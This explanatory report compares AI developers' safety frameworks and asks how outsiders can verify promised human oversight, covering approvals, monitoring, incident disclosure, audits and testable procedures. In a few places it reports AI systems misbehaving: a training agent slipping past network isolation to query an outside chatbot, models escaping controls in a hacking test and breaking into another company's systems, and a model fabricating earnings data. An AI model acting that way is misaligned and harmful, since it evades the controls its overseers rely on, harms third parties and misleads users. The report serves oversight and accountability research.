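# AI developers' safety frameworks and how outsiders verify that promised human oversight takes place

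## What safety frameworks promise about human oversight

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models, and who in the company decides whether a model goes ahead. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. Much of a framework deals with tests and technical safeguards. But people have to read the test results and act when a safeguard fails, so developers also promise that senior officers will approve or refuse a release, engineers will check what the AI has written, and staff on call will stop a training job that has gone wrong. It is hard for outsiders to verify that staff keep these promises, because nearly all of this work happens inside the company.

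Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic defined levels of capability, set out the safeguards each level would require, and committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit committed to evaluate their models for severe risks and limit those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists three of the sixteen as having already released detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

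Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the commitments in Seoul or later but had not published a framework.

### The oversight that developers claim

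The most formal kind of oversight is approval, where a model may not move to its next stage until someone with authority agrees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The move to internal deployment matters because a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

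Requiring approval to continue training a model is a newer idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. This was a recommendation, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn it into rules.

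In human review of AI-written code, an engineer reads a change a model has made, for instance to the software that will train its successor, and accepts it or sends it back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists code review among the measures that would limit a model's chances to sabotage its developer's work. But the measure is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, and Anthropic does not specify there that the reviewer is human. OpenAI has a partly automated version. 日本時事新聞 reported that, as a rule, employees who use OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, must run a tool called Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and returns them to the user, so the user's attention depends on what the tool selects.

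Other staff follow up on alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors the activity of the company's most capable models in training and pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

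Pausing a job requires both the authority to halt it and a switch that works. OpenAI has built a central system, the Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in their own program. If the Control Room goes down, output from frontier research jobs also stops. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to give the order.

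Finally, the board of directors can have a smaller role than the word "oversight" suggests. Anthropic periodically produces a risk report, which describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, make the final decision on each report. They then share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on how little Anthropic's models add to the danger from other developers' models.

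### Four questions about one alarm

When a company says that people oversee its AI, a listener may take it to mean that a procedure exists, that staff follow it, that they use judgement when following it, or that the system is safe. These claims need different evidence, and an incident at OpenAI shows how much they differ.

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported from the company's account. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

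OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month before, so a procedure existed, but it is less clear whether staff followed it. If the alarm had top priority and nobody could rule it out, staff deviated from the written procedure by taking two and a half hours. If the alarm had a lower priority, or if the responders at first believed it was false, the rule may have allowed the delay. To determine which happened, an outsider would need the alarm's priority and a record of what the responders concluded, and when.

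Judgement is even harder to observe. The three-minute figure measures only how soon somebody started looking. One engineer might have read the agent's whole record and reached a wrong conclusion in good faith, while another might have closed the alert without opening the record, and the log would show a prompt response for both. Similarly, an officer who signs every release request on the day it arrives satisfies the wording of an approval rule, whether or not they considered each request carefully.

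Responding to alerts promptly and carefully is not enough to make a system safe. The agent had already sent its questions out when the alarm went off, so stopping it faster would not have undone that. A rule can also cover too little. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the following month that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Even if staff had responded perfectly to every alert, those alerts would not have told them about the unmonitored runs.

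Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish two kinds of check that roughly correspond to these questions. In a compliance review, an independent outside party assesses whether a company does what its framework says. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to contain the risk. Whether a procedure exists and whether staff follow it are compliance questions, and whether it makes the system safe is an adequacy question. The question of judgement fits neither category well. A compliance reviewer with a checklist can confirm that the right officer signed on the right date without noticing that the officer never read the file.

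A review can find that a developer followed its procedures without showing that they were effective. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and it states that the review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company can also make compliance easier by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its policy, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Going ahead without the required safeguards would have breached the old policy, unless Anthropic invoked an escape clause about competitors, but it may not breach the new one.

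Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, because they thought candour about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. That seems a fair defence of the revision, but a clean compliance review is now weaker evidence of safety than it would have been under the earlier wording.

### Why a company's own word is weak evidence

The people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else. Homewood and colleagues point out that this gap also exists inside the company, where senior managers, directors and employees in other teams may have no good way of telling whether colleagues followed the rules. So a company's statement can be wrong even when the executive who signs it is sincere.

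A company that admits one of its safeguards does not work may also face bad publicity, more spending and further delays. Safeguards are already expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and it says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". Williams and Freund describe this pressure under Anthropic's earlier policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Such an incentive can matter even if nobody lies, because test results near a threshold leave room for interpretation and the company interprets them. The newer policy relies on published risk reports, but Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out, which Williams and Freund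 call "grading its own homework".

Self-reports still have some value, especially when they hurt the company. OpenAI gained little by revealing the gap in its monitoring or the two and a half hours in September, so readers can reasonably trust those admissions more than a general assurance that people are in control. But readers cannot tell from them how many other incidents stayed private. OpenAI's disclosure policy allows any employee to propose publishing an incident. If colleagues disagree about publishing it, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

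### Who the outsiders are and what they can see

Most outsiders, such as researchers, customers and campaigners, can only read what companies publish. This includes the framework, system cards that report a model's test results, and public versions of risk reports. Companies redact confidential material before publication. Anthropic has committed to disclosing each redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

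Contracted reviewers see what the company agrees to show them. Homewood and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from a review of public documents and organisation charts to one that adds internal reports, staff interviews, and access to the monitoring systems and code. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find.

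For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed two specialists who had doubts about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, thought that reviewers need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. He and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards both worried about reviewers sharing an office and socializing with the staff they are judging, which Edwards called "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These concerns conflict, because the conversations reviewers need to be well informed also lead to friendships with staff.

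Homewood and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check that is more formal than a review, typically covers legal obligations, and gives a higher level of assurance. An auditor would ordinarily expect to sample approvals or alerts and trace each one through the company's records. AI auditing is a young profession, and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

Regulators see what the law entitles them to, including the incident reports that companies must file. But under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company itself investigates an incident and decides whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting. A regulator who relies on these reports therefore sees only the incidents that OpenAI has classed as reportable.

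Journalists depend on what people tell them, so they can reveal things that no company would announce but cannot always resolve conflicting accounts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Newspaper readers cannot tell which account is right, but someone with access to staff lists and the team's recent work probably could in an afternoon.

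Former employees have seen the procedures in use and may know whether colleagues studied alerts or just dismissed them, which published documents seldom reveal. But they usually know only one part of the company, their knowledge goes out of date once they leave, and some have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise their old employer. Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Even former employees who are free to talk will rarely have kept the logs that would prove their account.

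## What accountability material a framework should contain

Outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise only if the developer has also committed to producing evidence. A framework therefore needs accountability material, meaning the roles, records, reports, change logs and complaint channels that let others hold the developer to its commitments. Without it, a reviewer who asks whether a release was properly approved may find that nobody was responsible for approving it, or that the person responsible kept no record.

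Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because it puts much of this material in one short section, "Governance". Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has eight governance items, and an earlier section adds rules on risk reports, deviations and redactions. The table separates what Anthropic says it will do from what it leaves to its own judgement.

| Component | Firm duty | Left to Anthropic's judgement |
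|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Maintain the post, with six listed duties | Which decisions are "relevant" enough to need the officer's approval; what unclear wording means |
| Risk reports | Publish one every three to six months | Which internal models to cover, apart from any doing large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| Deviations | Keep to the safeguards in the last report, or report departures | Which departures are "noteworthy" |
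| Redactions | Disclose each one | How much of a reason to give |
| Sharing inside the company | Show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Which employees |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Brief it regularly | How often |
| Complaints | Accept anonymous reports, investigate, update the board every quarter | Whether to tell the public about a confirmed breach |
| Non-disparagement clauses | Never use one to stop people raising safety concerns in public | Very little |
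| Internal review | Review its own implementation regularly | How often, and who does it |
| Third-party procedural review | Commission one about once a year | Which commitments are the "main" ones; whether to publish the result |
| Changes to the policy | Get board approval, publish by the effective date, log the differences | How much notice to give |

Anthropic's governance section contains only one "may", which concerns telling the public about a confirmed breach. Most of the leeway comes from words such as "relevant", "regularly" and "main". Elsewhere, Anthropic uses softer verbs, saying it will "strive to avoid" weakening the goals in its public safety roadmap just because it has failed to meet them. It also states that those goals are not hard commitments. Outsiders can easily check whether a risk report is late, but whether Anthropic left out a "noteworthy" deviation depends on how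 they and the company interpret that word.

### Who decides, and what needs approval

A framework should identify the decision-maker, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell an authorised decision from an unauthorised one. Anthropic names a role, which works as long as somebody always holds it and outsiders can find out who. Assigning the duty to a team is less reliable, because a company can reorganise the team. Constantin reported that OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed last August about whether OpenAI's preparedness team still existed.

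Anthropic's officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions under it, checks major contracts against it, ensures it has enough resources, receives reports of violations, and interprets unclear wording. This creates a conflict of interest, which Anthropic has partly addressed. Staff can complain instead to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. But there is no similar protection for interpretation. The policy does not require the officer to record or publish rulings on ambiguous wording, so a reviewer could learn a year later that an apparent breach was allowed under a reading nobody else had seen.

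A framework should state which decisions need a signature, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a missing signature means that a required approval was skipped. OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, ties approval to moves between stages. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

OpenAI also explains which safeguards it relies on at each stage, so a reviewer has some idea what evidence to ask for. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training to make the model behave. Once employees use the model for real work, OpenAI depends more on the model behaving as intended, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. OpenAI is less clear about who has to sign off. Its internal Safety Advisory Group *may* examine decisions at each stage,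 so a review that went ahead without the group would not necessarily break the rule. A board committee oversees the decisions.

Signatures are more informative if the approver had to read an argument first. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. A reviewer with the safety case can compare what the approver believed at the time with what happened. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI training and published some early guidelines for them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. But a rule about broad deployment does not by itself settle who approves a limited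 release or internal use.

### What the company has to report

Without a fixed reporting interval, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has nothing to report or has stopped looking. Each of Anthropic's risk reports must cover the dangers the company considered, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In each report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to use risky new models internally since the last report still seem reasonable. The public has almost no other way to learn about those decisions.

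Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, it could take a long time to make it without breaking the rule. To judge whether the company acted promptly, a reviewer would need to know when staff started using the model and when the worrying test results came in.

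Reports of deviations matter because outsiders otherwise see only the written procedure and the outcome, and have to assume that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic generally reports deviations in its next risk report, so the public may wait up to six months. OpenAI has set shorter deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which is a different kind of event. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case.

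OpenAI announced these targets on September 16, 2026, together with six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. If OpenAI meets the new deadlines, they would be a big improvement on an eleven-month wait.

Incident processes may not cover failures of human oversight. If a manager lets staff use a model without the required review and nothing goes wrong, the case might never enter the incident process, because no model has misbehaved. OpenAI promises to investigate any failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. That promise would cover a skipped review if the company counts human approval as a safeguard. A framework could make this clear by requiring staff to report skipped and late approvals.

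Readers also need to know what a report leaves out. If a company deletes passages without marking them, readers can't tell a thorough analysis that has been cut from a thin one. Anthropic added a duty to disclose redactions in version 3.4 of its framework, and said its previous report had already met that standard. The framework lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for a redaction, but allows others.

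The 200 or more employees who see the whole report act as a check on the public version, because they can object if it hides something important. Anthropic used to promise the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but it limited access in July because the company was growing and some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. A reviewer can easily check how many employees have access. It would also be worth asking what their roles are, since safety researchers would probably be quicker to object than senior managers.

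### Reviews, complaints and the freedom to speak

A framework should commit the company to looking for its own breaches and give a date and a responsible person, or outsiders will not know whether anyone looks. Anthropic promises internal reviews but gives neither. It also promises to commission an annual third-party review of its procedures, but not to publish the findings, so the public could learn that a review took place without learning whether Anthropic passed. Anthropic sets detailed conflict-of-interest conditions for the outsiders who review its risk reports and asks them to publish their findings, but it does not extend those terms to the procedural reviewer.

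OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four organisations that will examine its systems from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If a framework specified the systems, records and staff that reviewers could access, outsiders would have a firmer standard than an executive's remark for judging the arrangement.

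Some breaches leave no record, and only a colleague would know about them. Without a complaint channel that bypasses the managers involved, the board may never hear about them. Anthropic has to tell its board every quarter about reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate, so executives cannot keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. In early 2026 it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone.

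The public gets much less. Anthropic does not promise to publish even the number of complaints, although a yearly total would show whether staff use the channel and would reveal little about any one person. OpenAI employees who are overruled when they want an incident made public can appeal to senior leadership, as Fried and Sabin report, but that appeal also stays inside the company.

Limits on non-disparagement clauses make an absence of complaints more informative. A journalist who hears no criticism from former employees learns little if they might have signed away the right to criticise their employer. Anthropic's promise to limit these clauses covers job candidates as well as current and former staff, and it lets people reveal that such a clause exists.

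People may still keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They argue that abrupt dismissals have left colleagues "guessing where the line is", though they acknowledge that other versions of the events are circulating. Whichever version is right, a framework could reduce the guesswork by stating what safety staff may discuss with outside organisations and whose permission they need.

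### Rules for changing the rules

A framework should state how it can be changed, because outsiders can't catch a company breaking rules that it can quietly rewrite. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. This limitation matters because the document went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

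OpenAI has a different problem, because its promises are spread across several documents. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the main risk levels and decision-makers. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the older document as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The November document covers the reviews between stages. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the May framework is formally reviewed at least once every 12 months and that leaders such as the general counsel can propose updates. The Decoder notes that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements under the *Preparedness Framework* if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

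OpenAI admitted in August that its safety rulebook was outdated and that it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 did not include a new *Preparedness Framework*. An outsider therefore has to piece together which rules applied on a given day in November from an old framework awaiting replacement and two newer documents.

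### How three developers compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, includes sections on governance, updates and disclosures, with a record of past changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes the governance section as new and the update as an improvement overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how the company assessed that model under the framework and what independent testing the model went through. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

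| Component | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body |
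| What needs approval | Each risk report; "relevant" development and deployment decisions | Each move from research to internal use to public release | The safety case, before broad deployment |
| Published reports | Risk report every three to six months, plus system cards | System cards for its most advanced models | Reports on individual models, such as Gemini 4 Argon |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly procedural review; outside review of some risk reports | Outside tests of its most capable models; four embedded assessors in a pilot | Independent safety tests; other parties where appropriate |
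| Changes | Board approves; change log | Yearly review of the May framework; rewrite of the April 2025 framework under way | Record of past changes |

All three companies make the final decision internally. The most useful difference for checking oversight is probably in their reports. Companies usually publish a report on a particular model when they release it to the public, so these reports may reveal little about models that only employees have used. Anthropic's periodic reports can cover such models if the company judges them risky enough. OpenAI's rule about moves between stages, however, is easier to apply than Anthropic's rule about "relevant" decisions, because a reviewer can look up when staff first got access and ask for the review that should have come before it.

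### Published criteria for a good framework

Several groups have tried to define what a framework should include. An early attempt, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended nine processes. One was to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. In 2024 Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, including compliance, transparency and external scrutiny.

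*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing much of the risk management before the final training run to reduce the work left for later. Outsiders verifying oversight would therefore look for approvals given before the model existed, when it was still easy to refuse.

METR identified nine elements by comparing policies that companies had already published. By late 2025 it counted twelve such policies, including Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The elements include accountability and a process for updating the policy. But METR defines accountability as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight, so a company could meet the definition with a sentence about valuing independent scrutiny, without naming a reviewer or a date. Such lists help readers spot a missing subject, but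 readers still have to check each entry for a person, a deadline and a record.

### How much detail to publish

Developers and their critics disagree about how specific a framework's accountability material should be. Anthropic began with detailed lists of required controls and later moved away from them, and its experience supports both sides.

In 2024 Anthropic checked how well it had followed its first policy. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin for a sixfold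 increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but concluded it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It had decent reasons for both changes, since the short deadline had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. A three-day delay that produced better tests is not a serious failure. Still, two of the shortfalls were easy to recognise because the policy contained numbers, and after the revision the same conduct would be harder to identify as a breach. Anthropic could have kept the deadline and allowed exceptions, as long as somebody approved each one and recorded why.

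The argument that a framework can lock in bad practice is strongest for technical tests. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that research quickly made some prescribed methods obsolete. It also came to think that one of its original thresholds would have triggered stricter safeguards too early.

Outsiders cannot always check a rule, even when it is precise. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI-driven research depends partly on whether AI progress has reached double the rate that the company would expect without AI's help. Anthropic has defined this threshold carefully and revised it twice since February. But outsiders cannot measure how fast progress would have been without that help, so they depend on the company's estimate.

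Companies are sometimes justified in keeping security details secret, because the details could help a thief, but they don't need to hide every control. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to plant fake weights as traps for intruders. Disclosing that traps exist reveals little if their location stays secret, and an auditor could confirm privately that they were there. However, Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. In the policy itself it was replacing specific safeguards with more general standards, so the most detailed descriptions were in a document that the company had not promised to follow.

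Publishing details about human decisions carries much less of this risk. Knowing that a particular officer must approve a release, or that the board hears about complaints every quarter, does not help anyone steal a model. A rule about who signs off also does not go out of date when researchers invent a better test. A developer can keep its alarm settings confidential and still publish who responds to an alarm and how quickly.

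Detailed promises were less binding than they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Such weakening is easier to notice in a detailed framework. If the framework states a review interval, anyone can see it change from three months to six, but a company that promised to review itself "regularly" can start doing so half as often without changing the text.

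## Writing oversight procedures that outsiders can test

An oversight procedure is testable if two people looking at the same records would usually agree on whether staff followed it. Some promises are worded too vaguely to meet this standard, however much access a reviewer gets. For example, a company might promise that "qualified staff review significant internal deployments." It could decide afterwards that a deployment had not been significant, or that a colleague's quick glance counted as a review. Neither the company nor a critic could prove whether the promise had been kept.

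### Rewriting a promise part by part

A checkable version of the promise needs eight parts. The table fills them in for an imaginary developer.

| Part | Rewritten rule | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Someone asks to open a model to employees outside the team that trained it, or to give an internal model a permission on a published list, such as internet access. If access opens without a request, the opening is the event. | A manager skips the review because the change seems minor |
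| Responsible role | The deployment reviewer on duty, who has passed the company's reviewer training and does not work on the model or report to anyone who does | A member of the model's own team does the review |
| What the reviewer must see | The latest dangerous-capability test results, the permissions requested, unresolved alerts from training, and the monitoring plan | The reviewer decides before the test results exist |
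| Deadline | The reviewer decides before access opens | Employees start using the model first |
| Power to refuse | Access stays closed until the reviewer approves. Only the chief executive can overrule a refusal, in writing. | A product manager opens access after a refusal |
| Record | The access system numbers each event and stores the documents, the decision, the reasons, the reviewer's name and the times | An event has no reasons on file |
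| Exceptions | In a security emergency, the head of security may open access for up to 24 hours, and the review must finish within that time | Emergency access is still open on the third day |
| Publication | The company publishes yearly totals of eligible events, on-time, late and missed reviews, refusals and exceptions, and describes each missed review | The company leaves out the missed reviews |

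The trigger matters most, because it determines which cases anyone reviews. Someone has to judge whether something is "significant", and that person often wants to launch quickly, whereas a computer can log a request for access. Starting a review only when a model counts as dangerous is also risky, because staff could argue for months about whether it does while employees use the model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

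Some triggers require judgement, but a company can allow any of several people to make it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a risk report needs outside review if it covers "highly capable" models and its redactions hide too much for readers to assess its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that the redactions go too far, so one reluctant executive cannot prevent the review. The other condition has no similar protection, because the company alone decides whether a model is highly capable.

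A deadline should run from an event whose date a reviewer can find. When an outside review takes place, Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and it asks for their public comments within 30 days of receipt. A reviewer could confirm both dates from emails. In the imaginary rule, the deadline is when access opens, which the access system records.

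A reviewer's power to refuse access depends on what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If access opens automatically after two days without a response, a busy reviewer approves models by doing nothing. Anthropic's 2024 plans for protecting model weights had a better default, under which employees would get only temporary access, after giving a justification and obtaining approval. An auditor can also use the list of documents in the imaginary rule to reconstruct what the reviewer had available, but would need a different kind of test to find out whether the reviewer read them.

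Written exceptions are useful because a rule that makes no allowance for emergencies encourages staff to break it quietly. But a company that is free to change the rule also has an unwritten exception. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, a critic argued that the most important condition in Anthropic's old pause commitment was whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they did not. A developer can partly close this gap by judging each event under the version of the policy in force that day. An amendment then cannot excuse an earlier breach, but the company can still amend the rule the day before it would apply.

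### What a year of figures would show

Suppose the imaginary developer publishes these results for one year.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible events | 420 | 100% |
| Reviewed on time | 411 | 97.9% of eligible events |
| Reviewed late | 6 | 1.4% of eligible events |
| Missed | 3 | 0.7% of eligible events |
| Refused | 17 | 4.1% of the 417 completed reviews |

The 411 on-time reviews show that staff usually made a decision before allowing access, as required. The on-time rate doesn't measure the quality of those decisions, since a reviewer who approved every request within a minute would score 100%.

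In the six late cases, employees were using a model or a permission before the reviewer had finished. An outsider would want to know for how long, because ten minutes and two months both count as late, and whether any of the 17 refusals were among these six. If so, employees had already used something that the reviewer then refused.

The three missed reviews could be trivial, such as reviews of small changes to an old model, or they could matter more than everything else in the table, such as a review of the first internal use of the company's most capable model. The rule requires a description of each for this reason. It also matters how the company discovered them. If it found them through its own routine comparison of records, it has some ability to catch its mistakes, but if a journalist found them, there may be more missed reviews.

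The 17 refusals are evidence that reviewers can say no, but weaker evidence that they spot danger, because all 17 requests might have been refused over a missing form. The reasons for the refusals and the number that the chief executive overruled would help settle this. A year with no refusals would be harder to interpret, because teams might have prepared their requests well or reviewers might have approved everything they received.

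All the percentages depend on the count of 420 being complete. If staff also opened access on 80 occasions that nobody counted or reviewed, the true total would be 500, the on-time rate would be 82.2%, and there would be 83 missed reviews instead of three, but the published table would look the same. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs last summer were a similar blind spot.

So the company should take the total from the system that grants access. Counting review forms instead would leave out the events for which somebody forgot to file one, and those are the failures an outsider most wants to find. An auditor can then compare the total with account permissions and records of which models ran on the company's computers. The company also needs a rule for counting, because it could inflate the total by splitting launches into many small requests. Adding 200 trivial requests, all reviewed on time,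 would raise the score to 98.5% without making anything safer.

### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of compliance with its own Responsible Scaling Policy and found four shortfalls. Ambiguous wording in the policy complicated two of them.

Anthropic's policy did not clearly define the three-month test interval that the company overran by three days. The interval could end when the next round of tests starts or when it finishes, for example, and Anthropic might have been on time under one of those readings. The policy also did not make clear whether staff had to amend it when they replaced the placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Staff thought the new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

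The two remaining shortfalls concerned the quality of the tests. Some tests left out step-by-step reasoning or best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, so they could underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic had disclosed the omissions in an internal report and thought a large underestimate was unlikely. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the tests still showed that its models were far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Where the tests did not establish the required margin for a sixfold increase in scale, staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered this acceptable while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

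Anthropic responded by both tracking compliance better and loosening the rules. It lengthened the interval and gave up the sixfold margin. It also dropped a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, the kind of specific method that it thought new research could make obsolete. Testers now had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. That may be a better guide to the danger, since a determined attacker will not keep to a 1% limit. But an auditor, who could have checked the old figure against computing records, must now judge how hard an attacker would try.

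Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which seems plausible, but it did not publish how many commitments it had examined. Four failures out of ten would suggest a much less reliable company than four out of a hundred, and readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

### Wording with two readings

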